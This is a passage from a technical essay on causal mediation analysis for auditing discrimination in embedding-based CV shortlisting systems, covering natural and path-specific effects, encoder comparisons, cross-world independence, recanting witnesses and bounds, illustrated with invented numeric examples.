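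The mapping is the most useful of these ideas for an auditor, because it replaces a philosophical dispute with a list that critics can challenge. The auditor can write down which parts of a CV change with A, such as the name, the pronouns and membership of a women's engineering society, and report the effect of changing exactly those parts.

### Three causal graphs

Once the auditor has defined A, the split depends on where the embedding sits. The table uses K for the choice of encoder.

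| Arrangement | Causal graph | Unit | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head receives only the embedding | A → X → M → Y | An applicant | Zero by construction |
| The head also receives other inputs | A → X → M → Y and A → W → Y | An applicant | The effect through W |
| The encoder is the cause | K → M → Y and K → h → Y | A training run | No clear meaning unless the encoders share coordinates |

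An embedding can also replace the covariates C instead of acting as a mediator. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses this use and proves that an embedding can be adequate for comparing treatments but inadequate for splitting their effects.

### A head that receives only the embedding

If the head's only input is the embedding, then Y(a, m) = h(m), and a drops out. It follows that

NDE = E[h(M(0))] − E[h(M(0))] = 0

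NIE = E[h(M(1))] − E[h(M(0))] = TE.

The pure and total versions of the indirect effect are equal, because the head cannot respond to the embedding differently for different groups. In *Fair Clustering*, Bayer, Plečko and colleagues (2023) prove the equivalent result for algorithms that sort records into clusters without labels. If the group is not an input to the algorithm, its natural direct effect on the cluster is zero. In their tests on census and criminal-justice data, leaving out the group brought the measured direct effect close to zero, but noticeable indirect effects remained.

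The zero follows from the wiring and is no evidence of fairness. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show why with a hypothetical loan model. Clerks set the interest rate as

y = β₀ − x₁ − z,

where x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z is positive for white applicants and negative for others. A developer trains a model on these decisions but withholds z. If salary is unrelated to race, the model learns

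ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂,

where x₂ measures the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood and r is its correlation with z. The clerks ignored the neighbourhood, but the model uses it as a substitute for race. The model has no direct effect of race, although it learned from people who discriminated directly.

The size of r determines how much of the discrimination the model reproduces. Suppose z is +1 or −1, the two groups are equally large, and x₂ has the same spread as z. The clerks' average rates for the two groups differ by 2 units, and the model's differ by 2r², which is 0.5 if r is 0.5 and 1.62 if r is 0.9. With an embedding, the head can combine hundreds of numbers into a substitute for z, so if they jointly predict the group well, the model can reproduce nearly the whole difference.

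Bayer and colleagues contrast clustering with supervised learning because a clustering algorithm has no biased labels to copy. The shortlisting system combines the two cases, since its encoder is trained without hiring labels but its head is trained with them. In the worked example, dropping the question about career breaks left a gap of eight places per 100, all of it through the embedding. That figure applies if the head otherwise stays the same. A head retrained on the same past decisions could relearn part of the old penalty from traces of career breaks in the embedding, which would widen the gap again.

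### A head with other inputs

When the head also receives the application form, the decision is Y = h(M, W) and

NDE = E[h(M(0), W(1))] − E[h(M(0), W(0))].

This can differ from zero, as in the worked example, where the loss was six places per 100. A penalty for career breaks passes through the applicant's working life and the form before it reaches the head, so it is direct relative to M and indirect relative to W. Keith and colleagues warn against interpreting a natural direct effect as the group's own effect when the analysis leaves out relevant mediators. The CV and the form describe the same life, which complicates the assumptions needed to estimate the split from past data.

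Researchers who study the internals of generative models use the same arrangement. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) takes one internal representation as the mediator and treats the model's other components as the direct route. A small direct effect suggests that this representation carries most of the input's influence.

Some heads receive A itself, perhaps so that the developer can equalise outcomes. Bayer and colleagues show how this can create a direct effect where none existed. In their example, people of different races have identical browsing habits but live in different countries, and country influences which cluster they join. An algorithm that must put equal shares of each race in every cluster has to use race to cancel the influence of country. Similarly, a recruiter could close the eight-place gap by setting a lower cut-off for applicants with A = 1. The total effect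 would then be zero because the direct gain would offset an equal loss through the embedding.

### Paths within the record

An auditor can also split the effect before the record reaches the encoder by using path-specific effects, each of which is the effect of A along a chosen set of paths. In Pearl's definition, each arrow on the chosen paths transmits the change from A = 0 to A = 1, while every other arrow behaves as if A were still 0. Natural effects are a special case that only separates paths through the mediator from all other paths.

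Suppose a CV consists of a name, N, and qualifications, Q, so that M = g(N, Q), and the head receives only M. The effect along the path through the name is

E[h(g(N(1), Q(0)))] − E[h(g(N(0), Q(0)))].

Suppose changing only the names lowers the shortlisting rate from 34 to 32 per cent, and changing the qualifications as well lowers it to 26 per cent. Two percentage points of the eight-point drop then come through the name and six through qualifications. Both parts pass through the embedding, so the natural indirect effect includes both without separating them. The encoder mixes the name and the qualifications into one vector, so the auditor has to separate the two parts by editing the record.

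Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along paths that society considers unacceptable. Which paths are unacceptable depends on the job. For example, a fitness test may justify a gender gap in hiring builders but not accountants. Among the probability distributions that keep the unacceptable effect within chosen limits, they find the one closest to the observed distribution and base predictions on it. The "business necessity" and "redlining" effects that Yu and colleagues measured in CV screeners are also path-specific effects.

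### What the encoder adds

The recruiter may want to know how much of the eight-place loss comes from the encoder and how much was already in the CVs. Bayer and colleagues draw a similar distinction for clustering, dividing the indirect route into a link from the group to the features, which belongs to the data, and a link from the features to the cluster, which the algorithm learns. In the shortlisting system, the link in the data is A → X and the learned part is X → M → Y.

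Path-specific effects cannot divide the loss between these links, because the links lie one after the other on the same path. If either link transmits nothing, the whole effect disappears. Bayer and colleagues use this by adjusting the features until both groups' features have the same distribution. They do so with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with as little total change as possible. The indirect effect is then zero whatever the algorithm does with the features. An encoder that gave every CV the same vector would also produce no gap, however much the CVs differed.

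The natural indirect effect covers both links together, so it does not measure the contribution of representation learning. In the extreme case, an encoder that returns the record unchanged, g(X) = X, has learned nothing, but the entire effect of A still passes through its embedding.

A linear example shows what is missing. Let δ be the difference between the groups' records on some feature, and let γ be the weight that the encoder and head together give to it. The indirect effect is γδ, a product, and no part of it belongs to γ alone. But if a system with a reference encoder gives the feature a weight of γ₀, then

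γδ = γ₀δ + (γ − γ₀)δ.

The last term is what the new system adds relative to the reference. If the recruiter's system produces a gap of eight places and the same system with simple keyword counts produces a gap of five, the learned encoder adds three. It removes one place relative to a reference with a gap of nine, and adds all eight relative to an encoder that gives everyone the same vector. No reference is neutral, so a claim about what an encoder contributes means little without a named reference.

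*Mind the Gap* (2024) similarly splits a predictor's disparity into the part inherited from the true outcome and the part that arises when a developer rounds a probability to a yes or no. In one example, the best probability score is 0.1 + αx + βw, where x is the group and w is a mediator. Rounding turns a direct difference of α into α/β, so a difference of 0.10 becomes 0.20 if β is 0.5. A cut-off in the head can amplify differences along the indirect path in the same way, so some of a loss that passes through an embedding may come from the cut-off rather than the encoder.

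### The encoder as the cause

To isolate the encoder's contribution, a researcher has to change the encoder instead of the group. Let K = 0 stand for the reference encoder and K = 1 for the new one, and let D be the gap in the finished system's decisions about a fixed pool of applicants. The encoder's effect is E[D(1)] − E[D(0)].

The average here is over training runs rather than people. Training starts from random values and processes the data in a random order, so the same recipe can produce encoders with different gaps. A million applicants would give a precise figure for two particular encoders, but those encoders would still come from only one run of each recipe. A researcher needs several runs of each recipe to draw conclusions about the recipes themselves.

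Keeping the head fixed and feeding it the other encoder's vectors usually fails to isolate the encoder further, because the coordinates of an embedding are arbitrary. Suppose one encoder gives an applicant the vector (3, 1), and the head has learned the weights (1, −1) and shortlists anyone with a positive score. The applicant scores 3 − 1 = 2 and is shortlisted. A second encoder might store the same information in the opposite order, as (1, 3). The old head then computes 1 − 3 = −2 and rejects the applicant, although the applicant and the information are the same. A head trained on the second encoder would learn the weights (−1, 1) and restore the score of 2.

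The same holds for any rotation Q of the embedding space. Rotating every vector preserves all lengths and angles, so a head with rotated weights makes identical decisions, since (Qw)·(Qm) = w·m. The training objective need not favour one rotation over another, because the decoder can adapt in the same way. Two encoders may also produce vectors with different numbers of dimensions, and then the old head cannot run at all.

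This undermines a split of the encoder's effect into natural direct and indirect effects. The choice of encoder affects the vectors and, through training, the head. A nested counterfactual would combine the head trained on one encoder's vectors with vectors from the other encoder, and its value could reflect nothing more than mismatched coordinates. The problem does not arise when A is the cause, because M(0) and M(1) then come from the same encoder.

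Software that ranks applicants by cosine similarity is a partial exception, because it has no trained head and a rotation leaves the angles between vectors unchanged. A researcher can also learn a map from one embedding space to the other before swapping, but the result depends on the quality of the map. Otherwise, the workable comparison is between whole systems, each with a new head trained in the same way on the same labels. The difference between the systems' gaps is a total effect of the encoder, which includes the head's adaptation to it.

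## The assumptions that identify natural effects

Splitting the loss of 12 places per 100 applicants in the shortlisting example required assuming that every rate in the table was causal. In a real audit, someone has to justify that assumption. Assumptions identify an effect if, together with unlimited data, they would determine its value. Identifying natural effects requires all the assumptions that identify a total effect, plus conditions on the mediator, one of which concerns two circumstances that no applicant can experience together.

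### Consistency and overlap

Consistency is the assumption that connects counterfactuals to the recruiter's records. An applicant with A = a has the embedding M = M(a), and an applicant with A = a and M = m receives the decision Y = Y(a, m). *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this can fail. One person's outcome may depend on other people's exposure, as when vaccinating one person protects others. People who choose a treatment may also respond to it differently from people assigned to it. The first problem arises when a recruiter has a fixed number of places, because each applicant who gets a place takes it from someone else.

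Mediation adds the requirement that the outcome depend on the mediator's value and not on how the mediator came to have it, as Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) point out in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*. In Pearl's drug example, aspirin that a patient takes for a headache must have the same effect as the same dose taken on a researcher's instructions.

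Overlap requires both groups to occur at every value of the covariates C. It also requires every mediator value that occurs under A = 0 to be possible under A = 1 at the same value of C, so that P(M = m | A = 1, C) > 0. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a health programme with group sessions that patients with severe mobility problems can't attend. None of these patients ever join, so the data can't show how the programme would affect them. The mediator requirement applies only in this direction because the NDE and its corresponding NIE both use Y(1, M(0)), and neither uses Y(0, M(1)). Overlap is the only one of the assumptions that researchers can check against their data.

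### Four no-confounding conditions

VanderWeele (2016) lists four further conditions in *Mediation Analysis*. *BayesGmed*, a paper about a software package, writes them as independence statements. The symbol ⟂ means that, among people with the same values of the variables after "given", knowing one quantity gives no information about the other.

| Condition | Formal statement | Everyday violation |
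|---|---|---|
| No cause–outcome confounding | Y(a, m) ⟂ A given C | Patients who already feel better are more likely to join a health programme |
| No mediator–outcome confounding | Y(a, m) ⟂ M given A and C | A bereavement leads people to take antidepressants and also makes them depressed |
| No cause–mediator confounding | M(a) ⟂ A given C | People who see doctors regularly are more likely to join the programme and also use medical care better |
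| No mediator–outcome confounder that the cause affects | Y(a, m) ⟂ M(a′) given C | Chest compressions change the heart rhythm, which affects both the return of circulation and the brain |

Randomising the cause removes cause–outcome and cause–mediator confounding, but not mediator–outcome confounding, because the mediator itself isn't randomised. VanderWeele gives the example of a randomised trial of cognitive behavioural therapy. The therapy reduced depressive symptoms after three months, but the patients who received it also took more antidepressants, which might have accounted for the improvement. In a standard regression, antidepressants appear to make depression worse and the therapy's direct effect appears larger than its total effect, probably because people in difficult circumstances were more likely to take the drugs.

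Imai and colleagues find the same weakness in an experiment on news coverage. Students watched a television report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The researchers assigned each student a report at random but could not randomise the mediator, how much each student cared about public order. Conservative students might have cared more about order and also been more tolerant of the Klan.

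The hardest condition to satisfy is that the cause must not affect any confounder of the mediator and the outcome. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* splits the effect of bystander CPR into a part that works by restarting the circulation and a part that does not. The first heart rhythm was recorded after compressions began, so the compressions may have influenced it. The study therefore presents its rhythm-adjusted results as a conservative lower bound rather than a correction. VanderWeele warns that such confounders become more likely as the time between the cause and the mediator grows. When A is the group an applicant was born into, that interval can be decades.

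### Sequential ignorability

Imai and colleagues compress the no-confounding conditions into two lines, which they call sequential ignorability:

{Y(a, m), M(a′)} ⟂ A given C

Y(a, m) ⟂ M(a′) given A = a′ and C

Both lines must hold for every m and every combination of a and a′. The upper line means that the cause is effectively random among people with the same covariates. The lower line means that the mediator is effectively random among people with the same cause and covariates. Imai and colleagues consider this easier to judge than Pearl's condition, which compares counterfactuals directly, because a researcher only has to ask whether the mediator is effectively random.

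That question is harder than it sounds, because a and a′ may differ. Set a = 1 and a′ = 0. The lower line then requires that, among applicants with A = 0, the embedding they actually have reveals nothing about the decision they would have received under A = 1. By the upper line, these applicants are representative of everyone with the same covariates, so the independence extends to everyone:

Y(1, m) ⟂ M(0) given C

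This is cross-world independence. A researcher who says only that the mediator is "as good as random" therefore assumes it too, perhaps without noticing. Imai and colleagues prove that sequential ignorability implies Pearl's conditions. The two sets of conditions are equivalent when the cause is randomised and the researcher wants to identify both versions of the indirect effect.

### Deriving the mediation formula

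The NDE and the NIE both depend on E[Y(1, M(0))], and the mediation formula expresses this average in terms of observed data. Pearl proved the central steps in 2001. In the derivation below, Σ sums over all values of m and c.

1. Sort people by their covariates and by the value of M(0), then average over the resulting groups. This is arithmetic and needs no assumption.

   Σ E[Y(1, M(0)) | M(0) = m, c] P(M(0) = m | c) P(c)

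2. In a group where M(0) = m, replace Y(1, M(0)) with Y(1, m). This uses consistency.

   Σ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, c] P(M(0) = m | c) P(c)

3. Drop M(0) = m from the average of Y(1, m). This uses cross-world independence.

   Σ E[Y(1, m) | c] P(M(0) = m | c) P(c)

4. Take the average of Y(1, m) from people with A = 1 and the distribution of M(0) from people with A = 0. This uses the absence of cause–outcome and cause–mediator confounding, and both groups must exist at every c.

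   Σ E[Y(1, m) | A = 1, c] P(M(0) = m | A = 0, c) P(c)

5. Among people with A = 1, look only at those whose mediator is m. This uses the absence of mediator–outcome confounding, and overlap guarantees that such people exist.

   Σ E[Y(1, m) | A = 1, M = m, c] P(M(0) = m | A = 0, c) P(c)

6. Replace the counterfactuals with the recorded values, using consistency again.

   Σ E[Y | A = 1, M = m, c] P(M = m | A = 0, c) P(c)

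Everything in the last line comes from ordinary records. Subtracting the corresponding expression for E[Y(0, M(0))] gives

NDE = Σ {E[Y | A = 1, m, c] − E[Y | A = 0, m, c]} P(m | A = 0, c) P(c)

NIE = Σ E[Y | A = 1, m, c] {P(m | A = 1, c) − P(m | A = 0, c)} P(c).

Pearl interprets the NDE formula as an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each mediator value is under A = 0. In the shortlisting example, which has no covariates, the formula gives the rate of 0.28 used to calculate the NDE of −0.06.

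Step 3 uses cross-world independence. Before that step, the expression contains the average of Y(1, m) among people with a particular M(0), which no dataset can provide. Afterward, it multiplies two quantities that can be estimated from separate groups of people.

### Why ordinary experiments cannot check the cross-world step

A researcher can learn the distribution of M(0) by randomising A and observing the people who receive A = 0, and the distribution of Y(1, m) by randomising both A and M. Neither experiment, however large, can show whether the people with a high M(0) also have a high Y(1, m), because seeing M(0) requires A = 0 and seeing Y(1, m) requires A = 1. This matters because, as Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) explain in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, an indirect effect depends partly on whether the people whose mediator responds most to the cause are also those whose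 outcome responds most to the mediator.

Testing the same people twice, as Robins and Greenland had in mind, would check the condition only if researchers could restore everything to its original state between tests. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) notes that such a trial is rarely possible. For example, researchers can't return a patient to the state before an operation or have a person repeat childhood.

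### Pearl's model and Robins's model

Two researchers can draw the same causal graph and disagree about whether it identifies natural effects. In Pearl's model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it:

A = f_A(ε_A), M = f_M(A, ε_M), Y = f_Y(A, M, ε_Y)

The model also requires the error terms to be independent of one another. Setting A to 0 in the equation for M, and A to 1 in the equation for Y, gives

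M(0) = f_M(0, ε_M) and Y(1, m) = f_Y(1, m, ε_Y).

The only random part of M(0) is ε_M, and the only random part of Y(1, m) is ε_Y. Because these errors are independent, M(0) and Y(1, m) are also independent, so cross-world independence holds.

Robins's model (FFRCISTG) makes only three assumptions about the same graph: M(a) ⟂ A, Y(a, m) ⟂ A, and Y(a, m) ⟂ M(a) given A = a. Each assumption uses a single value a throughout, so an experiment could in principle test it. The model does not restrict the relation between Y(1, m) and M(0). *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes Pearl's model as a submodel of Robins's because it makes all of Robins's assumptions and adds others. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) shows the difference graphically, drawing double-headed arrows between counterfactuals from different worlds under Robins's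 model, which allows such dependence, and omitting them under Pearl's.

Whether VanderWeele's list is enough to identify natural effects depends on the causal model. Both *BayesGmed* and the CPR study treat the condition that the cause affects no confounders as equivalent to cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez show that this is right only under Pearl's model. Under Robins's model, cross-world independence can fail even when the cause affects no confounders.

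### The recanting witness

Even Pearl's model fails to identify natural effects when the cause affects a mediator–outcome confounder. Steen and Vansteelandt give the example of a randomised trial of job-search workshops. The workshops (A) may raise an unemployed person's confidence (L). Confidence may then help the person find work (M) and also improve their mental health (Y) in other ways. The equations for L, M and Y are

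L = f_L(A, ε_L), M = f_M(A, L, ε_M), Y = f_Y(A, L, M, ε_Y),

and the counterfactuals are

M(0) = f_M(0, L(0), ε_M) and Y(1, m) = f_Y(1, L(1), m, ε_Y).

M(0) now depends on L(0), and Y(1, m) depends on L(1). L(0) and L(1) are both values of the same person's confidence, and both contain ε_L, so M(0) and Y(1, m) are generally related even though all the error terms are independent.

Measuring L does not solve the problem. Under Pearl's model, the average becomes

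E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E[Y | A = 1, L = l, M = m] P(M = m | A = 0, L = l′) P(L(1) = l, L(0) = l′),

where the sum runs over m, l and l′. The data show how common each level of confidence is with the workshops and without them. They don't show which people would change level. Holding L constant like an ordinary covariate would not help either, because it would block the path from the workshops through confidence to work, which is part of the indirect effect.

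An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose half of the participants would be confident with the workshops and half would be confident without them. Confident people find work 80 per cent of the time and others 20 per cent, whether or not they attended. Among those who attended, only people who are both confident and employed recover. The recovery rate with the workshops is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

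If the workshops change nobody's confidence, then M(0) and M(1) are equal for every participant, E[Y(1, M(0))] is also 0.40 and the NIE is zero. But the workshops might reverse everyone's confidence, reassuring half of the participants and discouraging the rest. Everyone who is confident after attending would otherwise have lacked confidence, and only 20 per cent of them would have found work. E[Y(1, M(0))] falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the NIE rises to 0.30. Both cases produce the same data, including the measurements of confidence.

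Researchers call a variable like L a "recanting witness", after a witness who changes their story. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, explain that the cause has to take one value along one path and a different value along another. In the workshop example, the calculation requires the value L would have with the workshops for the path to Y, but the value it would have without them for the path to M. VanderWeele notes that researchers can still measure the effect through L and M together, because L then counts as part of the mediator. However, they can no longer tell how much passes through M alone.

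### Knee surgery

Andrews and Didelez construct a case in which cross-world independence fails although no such confounder exists. The cause is knee replacement surgery, the mediator is whether the patient walks at a normal speed, and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a genetic marker, U, that starts to act at about age 50. It damages the natural knee joint and so slows people down, unless surgery has replaced the joint. It also impairs healing, so people with the marker are more likely to have scars after surgery, which reduce their quality of life.

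Among patients who had surgery, U affects quality of life but not walking speed, because the joint is artificial. Among patients who did not have surgery, U affects quality of life only through walking speed, because there are no surgical scars. U does not confound walking speed and quality of life in either group. All three of Robins's conditions hold, and an experiment that randomised surgery and walking speed would not reveal a problem. But U affects both M(0), the walking speed without surgery, and Y(1, m), the quality of life with surgery. Andrews and Didelez call U a cross-world confounder.

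Nobody has found a gene with all of these properties, although studies have linked both walking speed and scarring to genetics. The example also assumes that scars never slow anyone's walking. If they did, scarring would be an ordinary recanting witness. The example shows that checking a causal graph for recanting witnesses is not enough to establish that natural effects are identified. An analyst also has to ask whether some hidden trait affects the mediator under one value of the cause and the outcome under the other.

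To see how much error such a trait could cause, Andrews and Didelez compared the true effects with the mediation formula's results in simulations covering 327,680 parameter combinations. For a binary outcome and plausible parameters, the error in the NDE never exceeded about four percentage points, but in the worst case this was a relative difference of almost 70 per cent because the effect itself was small. For a quality-of-life score on a continuous scale, the error reached about three residual standard deviations. These figures come from one invented mechanism, and a different one could produce larger or smaller errors.

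### What the data support without cross-world independence

An analyst who accepts Robins's conditions but not cross-world independence can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values of an effect that fit the data. For a binary mediator and a binary outcome, Andrews and Didelez give bounds that Robins and Richardson derived. The smallest possible value of E[Y(1, M(0))] is

max(0, P(M = 0 | A = 0) + E[Y | A = 1, M = 0] − 1) + max(0, P(M = 1 | A = 0) + E[Y | A = 1, M = 1] − 1),

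and the largest is

min(P(M = 0 | A = 0), E[Y | A = 1, M = 0]) + min(P(M = 1 | A = 0), E[Y | A = 1, M = 1]).

Subtracting E[Y | A = 0] from each gives the bounds on the NDE. With the shortlisting figures, the smallest value is

max(0, 0.4 + 0.1 − 1) + max(0, 0.6 + 0.4 − 1) = 0,

and the largest is

min(0.4, 0.1) + min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.5.

Since E[Y | A = 0] is 0.34, the NDE could lie anywhere from −0.34 to 0.16, a range that includes the estimate of −0.06. The NIE could lie anywhere from −0.28 to 0.22.

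The range is wide because the data determine the sizes of certain sets of applicants but not how the sets overlap. Under A = 0, 60 per cent of applicants would have a strong match. Under A = 1, the head would shortlist 40 per cent of applicants if all of them had a strong match, and 10 per cent if none did. Suppose the 40 per cent all belong to the 60 per cent who would have a strong match under A = 0, and the 10 per cent all belong to the remainder. Then half of all applicants would be shortlisted. If the sets overlap in the least favourable way, nobody would be. Cross-world independence means the sets overlap only as much as they would by chance, which gives 28 per cent.

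Only further assumptions can narrow these bounds. They are not a confidence interval, so data on more applicants would not change them. For example, it seems reasonable to assume that no applicant loses a place because of a strong match. If so, of every 100 applicants under A = 1, 10 would get a place with or without a strong match, 30 would get one only with a strong match, and 60 would never get one. E[Y(1, M(0))] must then lie between 0.10 and 0.40, so the NDE lies between −0.24 and 0.06, and its sign remains unknown.

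*Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) says that natural effects need some form of cross-world independence, but Andrews and Didelez point out that other assumptions can replace the usual one. Robins and Greenland proposed assuming that the cause's direct effect on each person is the same at every mediator value. Every controlled direct effect then equals the NDE, and researchers can estimate it even with a measured recanting witness. That assumption fails in the shortlisting system, because the direct penalty applies only inside the strong-match region. Linear equations without interactions would also identify the effects, but a head with a cut-off isn't linear.

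Bounds from real data can be just as inconclusive. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) analyses medical data without assuming cross-world independence and obtains wide bounds that include an indirect effect of zero. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, prove more generally that when the cause, mediator and outcome are binary, the bounds can never show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative if an experimenter randomises only the cause and assumes nothing about the mediator.

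### Are untestable effects useful?

Naimi and colleagues argue that epidemiologists should mostly avoid natural effects. They object that a nested counterfactual joins two states that can't exist together, that no data can support or refute the independence it requires, and that no policy corresponds to it. In their example, women who receive hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and have more mammograms, which detect more breast cancers. A health service can decide which women to screen, but it can't give each untreated woman the screening she would have had if she had received the therapy. Naimi and colleagues therefore prefer controlled direct effects, which measure how much of the therapy's effect would remain under a fixed screening policy.

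Controlled direct effects require fewer assumptions than natural effects. VanderWeele identifies them using only the conditions on cause–outcome and mediator–outcome confounding, and considers these effects often more relevant to policy. But as Naimi and colleagues concede, they have no general indirect counterpart, so an auditor cannot use them to determine how much of a gap passes through the embedding.

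Defenders of natural effects reply that explanation is a legitimate aim in itself. Nguyen and colleagues separate analyses that explain a total effect from analyses that predict the result of an intervention, and they place natural effects in the first group. Pearl also disputes the claim about policy, since a manufacturer might remove a drug's side effect without fixing anyone's aspirin intake. Naimi and colleagues answer that specifying such a change always introduces a new variable, and that fixing this variable produces a controlled direct effect in a larger graph. Pearl had made nearly the same observation in 2001, but saw it as a reason to avoid the extra variable. The two sides agree on most of the mathematics but differ over whether a researcher must name the intervention first. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) name the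 intervention and define direct and indirect effects without counterfactuals that set the mediator.

Researchers who test causal mechanisms without formal mediation analysis still need assumptions. Blackwell and colleagues examined 161 recent political science articles that tested causal mechanisms and found that only 16 used formal mediation analysis. About 40 per cent instead checked whether the cause affected the proposed mediator. This check can't establish an indirect effect, and it can rule one out only under the assumption, which few authors state, that the cause never moves the mediator in opposite directions for different people.

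Andrews and Didelez accept the criticisms but still consider mediation analysis useful. They ask researchers to defend cross-world independence with subject knowledge, as they do with the knee, and to report bounds where possible. For the recruiter, this would mean publishing the range from −0.34 to 0.16 beside the estimate of −0.06. The objection that no intervention matches the effect applies in full if A is the applicant's group. It is weaker if A is only a name on a CV, because an auditor can give the head either embedding, whereas a doctor can't give a patient a different screening history.

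## Whether an embedding meets the confounding assumptions

In the knee surgery example, an analyst has to defend cross-world independence with incomplete medical knowledge. With an embedding, the recruiter knows part of the system exactly, because the encoder and the head are programs and the recruiter can list all their inputs. Whether the confounding assumptions hold then depends on who makes the final decision and what information they use.

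| Who decides, and from what | Decision Y(a, m) for one applicant | Do the data determine the split for group membership? |
|---|---|---|
| The head, from M, A and C | h(m, a, c) | Yes, if C covers every common cause of group and record |
| The head, from M and other inputs W that A affects | h(m, W(a)) | Generally not |
| A person who has read the record, with the model's output | r(X(a), m), where r is the person's rule | Generally not |

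### The head receives only the embedding, group and covariates

Suppose the head's only inputs are the embedding M and perhaps the group A and the covariates C. Among applicants with the same covariates c, the decision Y(a, m) = h(m, a, c) is constant for fixed a and m. A constant is independent of everything, so there is no cause–outcome or mediator–outcome confounding, and cross-world independence holds. This follows from the definitions alone, without Pearl's model. To violate these assumptions, a hidden trait like the genetic marker in the knee example would have to change h(m, 1, c) for some applicants, but a trait can affect the head's output only through its inputs, which are fixed here.

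A head that breaks ties at random is not a problem if the draw is unrelated to the applicant. If places are limited, the auditor also has to hold the cut-off score fixed, so that one applicant's result does not depend on another's.

This argument uses a distinction from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, between a person's true features and an algorithm's inputs. To find an input's effect on the output, an analyst needs to know only that inputs cause outputs, and can ignore how the true features affect one another. For example, diligence may improve both an applicant's CV and their later work, but it can affect the shortlist only by changing what the head receives. If Y were job performance or loan repayment instead of the program's decision, diligence would again be a common cause of the record and the outcome.

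Janzing and colleagues also show why an auditor should run the program instead of only comparing its past outputs. They consider a function that returns the first of its two inputs, in data where the two are always equal. Comparing past cases suggests that the second input matters, but changing it alone never changes the output.

One condition remains, M(a) ⟂ A given C. If it holds, then

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ h(m, 1, c) P(M = m | A = 0, c) P(c).

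The auditor takes the embeddings of applicants with A = 0, runs the head on them with the group input set to 1, and averages the decisions, weighting each level of C by its share of all applicants.

Computing the embedding with software does not prevent confounding between group and record. Suppose two thirds of applicants with A = 0 grew up in a region with well-funded schools, compared with one third of applicants with A = 1. Suppose also that 80 per cent of applicants from this region have a strong match, compared with 20 per cent from elsewhere, whatever their group. The overall rates of strong matches are then 60 per cent for A = 0 and 40 per cent for A = 1, as in the shortlisting example. If the head shortlisted exactly the strong matches, the gap would be 20 places per 100 applicants. An auditor who left out region would attribute all 20 to the group's effect through the embedding,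 although there is no gap between the groups either within the region or outside it.

The recruiter's files can also mislead because they contain only people who applied. If members of one group apply only when they have excellent qualifications, the files will understate how much group affects records. Neither problem arises when A is a name that an experimenter assigns at random.

### The head also receives inputs that the group affects

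When the head also uses the application form, W, a person's group can affect the answers, such as whether they declare a career break. The decision is now Y(a, m) = h(m, W(a)), and both natural effects depend on

E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[h(M(0), W(1))].

To calculate this average, the auditor has to know how the embedding an applicant would have under A = 0 is related to the answers the same applicant would give under A = 1. No file contains both. They are unlikely to be independent, because a career break changes both the CV and the form, and an illness can too. Even the complete source code of h would not show how they are related, because that depends on the applicants.

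A variable like W is an exposure-induced confounder if it also affects the record. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* describes such confounders as almost always present in research on health inequalities, because socio-economic circumstances affect nearly every part of life. The same is probably true of hiring and lending records.

An invented example shows how much the auditor can still learn. Suppose the head shortlists every applicant who has a strong match and no career break. Assume also that nothing confounds group with the CV or the form. The recruiter's files contain these numbers per 100 applicants:

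| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No career break, strong match (shortlisted) | 56 | 30 |
| No career break, no strong match | 24 | 30 |
| Career break, strong match | 4 | 10 |
| Career break, no strong match | 16 | 30 |

The total effect is 0.30 − 0.56 = −0.26. To split it, the auditor needs the share of applicants who would have a strong match under A = 0 and no career break under A = 1. Sixty per cent meet the first description and 60 per cent meet the second, so between 20 and 60 per cent meet both. The answer depends on what the auditor is willing to assume:

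| Assumption | E[Y(1, M(0))] | NDE | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.20 to 0.60 | −0.36 to 0.04 | −0.30 to 0.10 |
| Breaks and CVs have no hidden common cause (Pearl's model) | 0.32 to 0.42 | −0.24 to −0.14 | −0.12 to −0.02 |
| Pearl's model, and W(0) is independent of W(1) | 0.36 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Pearl's model, and A = 1 never removes a break | 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.12 |

Under Pearl's model, the only unknown is the share of applicants who would have no break under either value of A. According to the files, this share is between 40 and 60 per cent. Under A = 0, 70 per cent of applicants without a break have a strong match, compared with 20 per cent of applicants with a break. If 40 per cent would have no break either way, another 20 per cent would have a break only under A = 0, and the average is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the share is 60 per cent, the average is 0.6 × 0.7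 = 0.42.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele (2012), in *On Identification of Natural Direct Effects*, prove that monotonicity is enough for identification when the confounder is a single yes-or-no variable. Here monotonicity means that belonging to the group with A = 1 can cause a career break but never prevent one. Everyone without a break under A = 1 would then have none under A = 0 either, which gives the figure of 0.42. Lai, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*, discuss the alternative assumption that W(0) and W(1) are independent. Independence is hard to believe for career breaks, because a person with a chronic illness would be likely to have one in either group. The indirect effect is twice as large under monotonicity as under independence.

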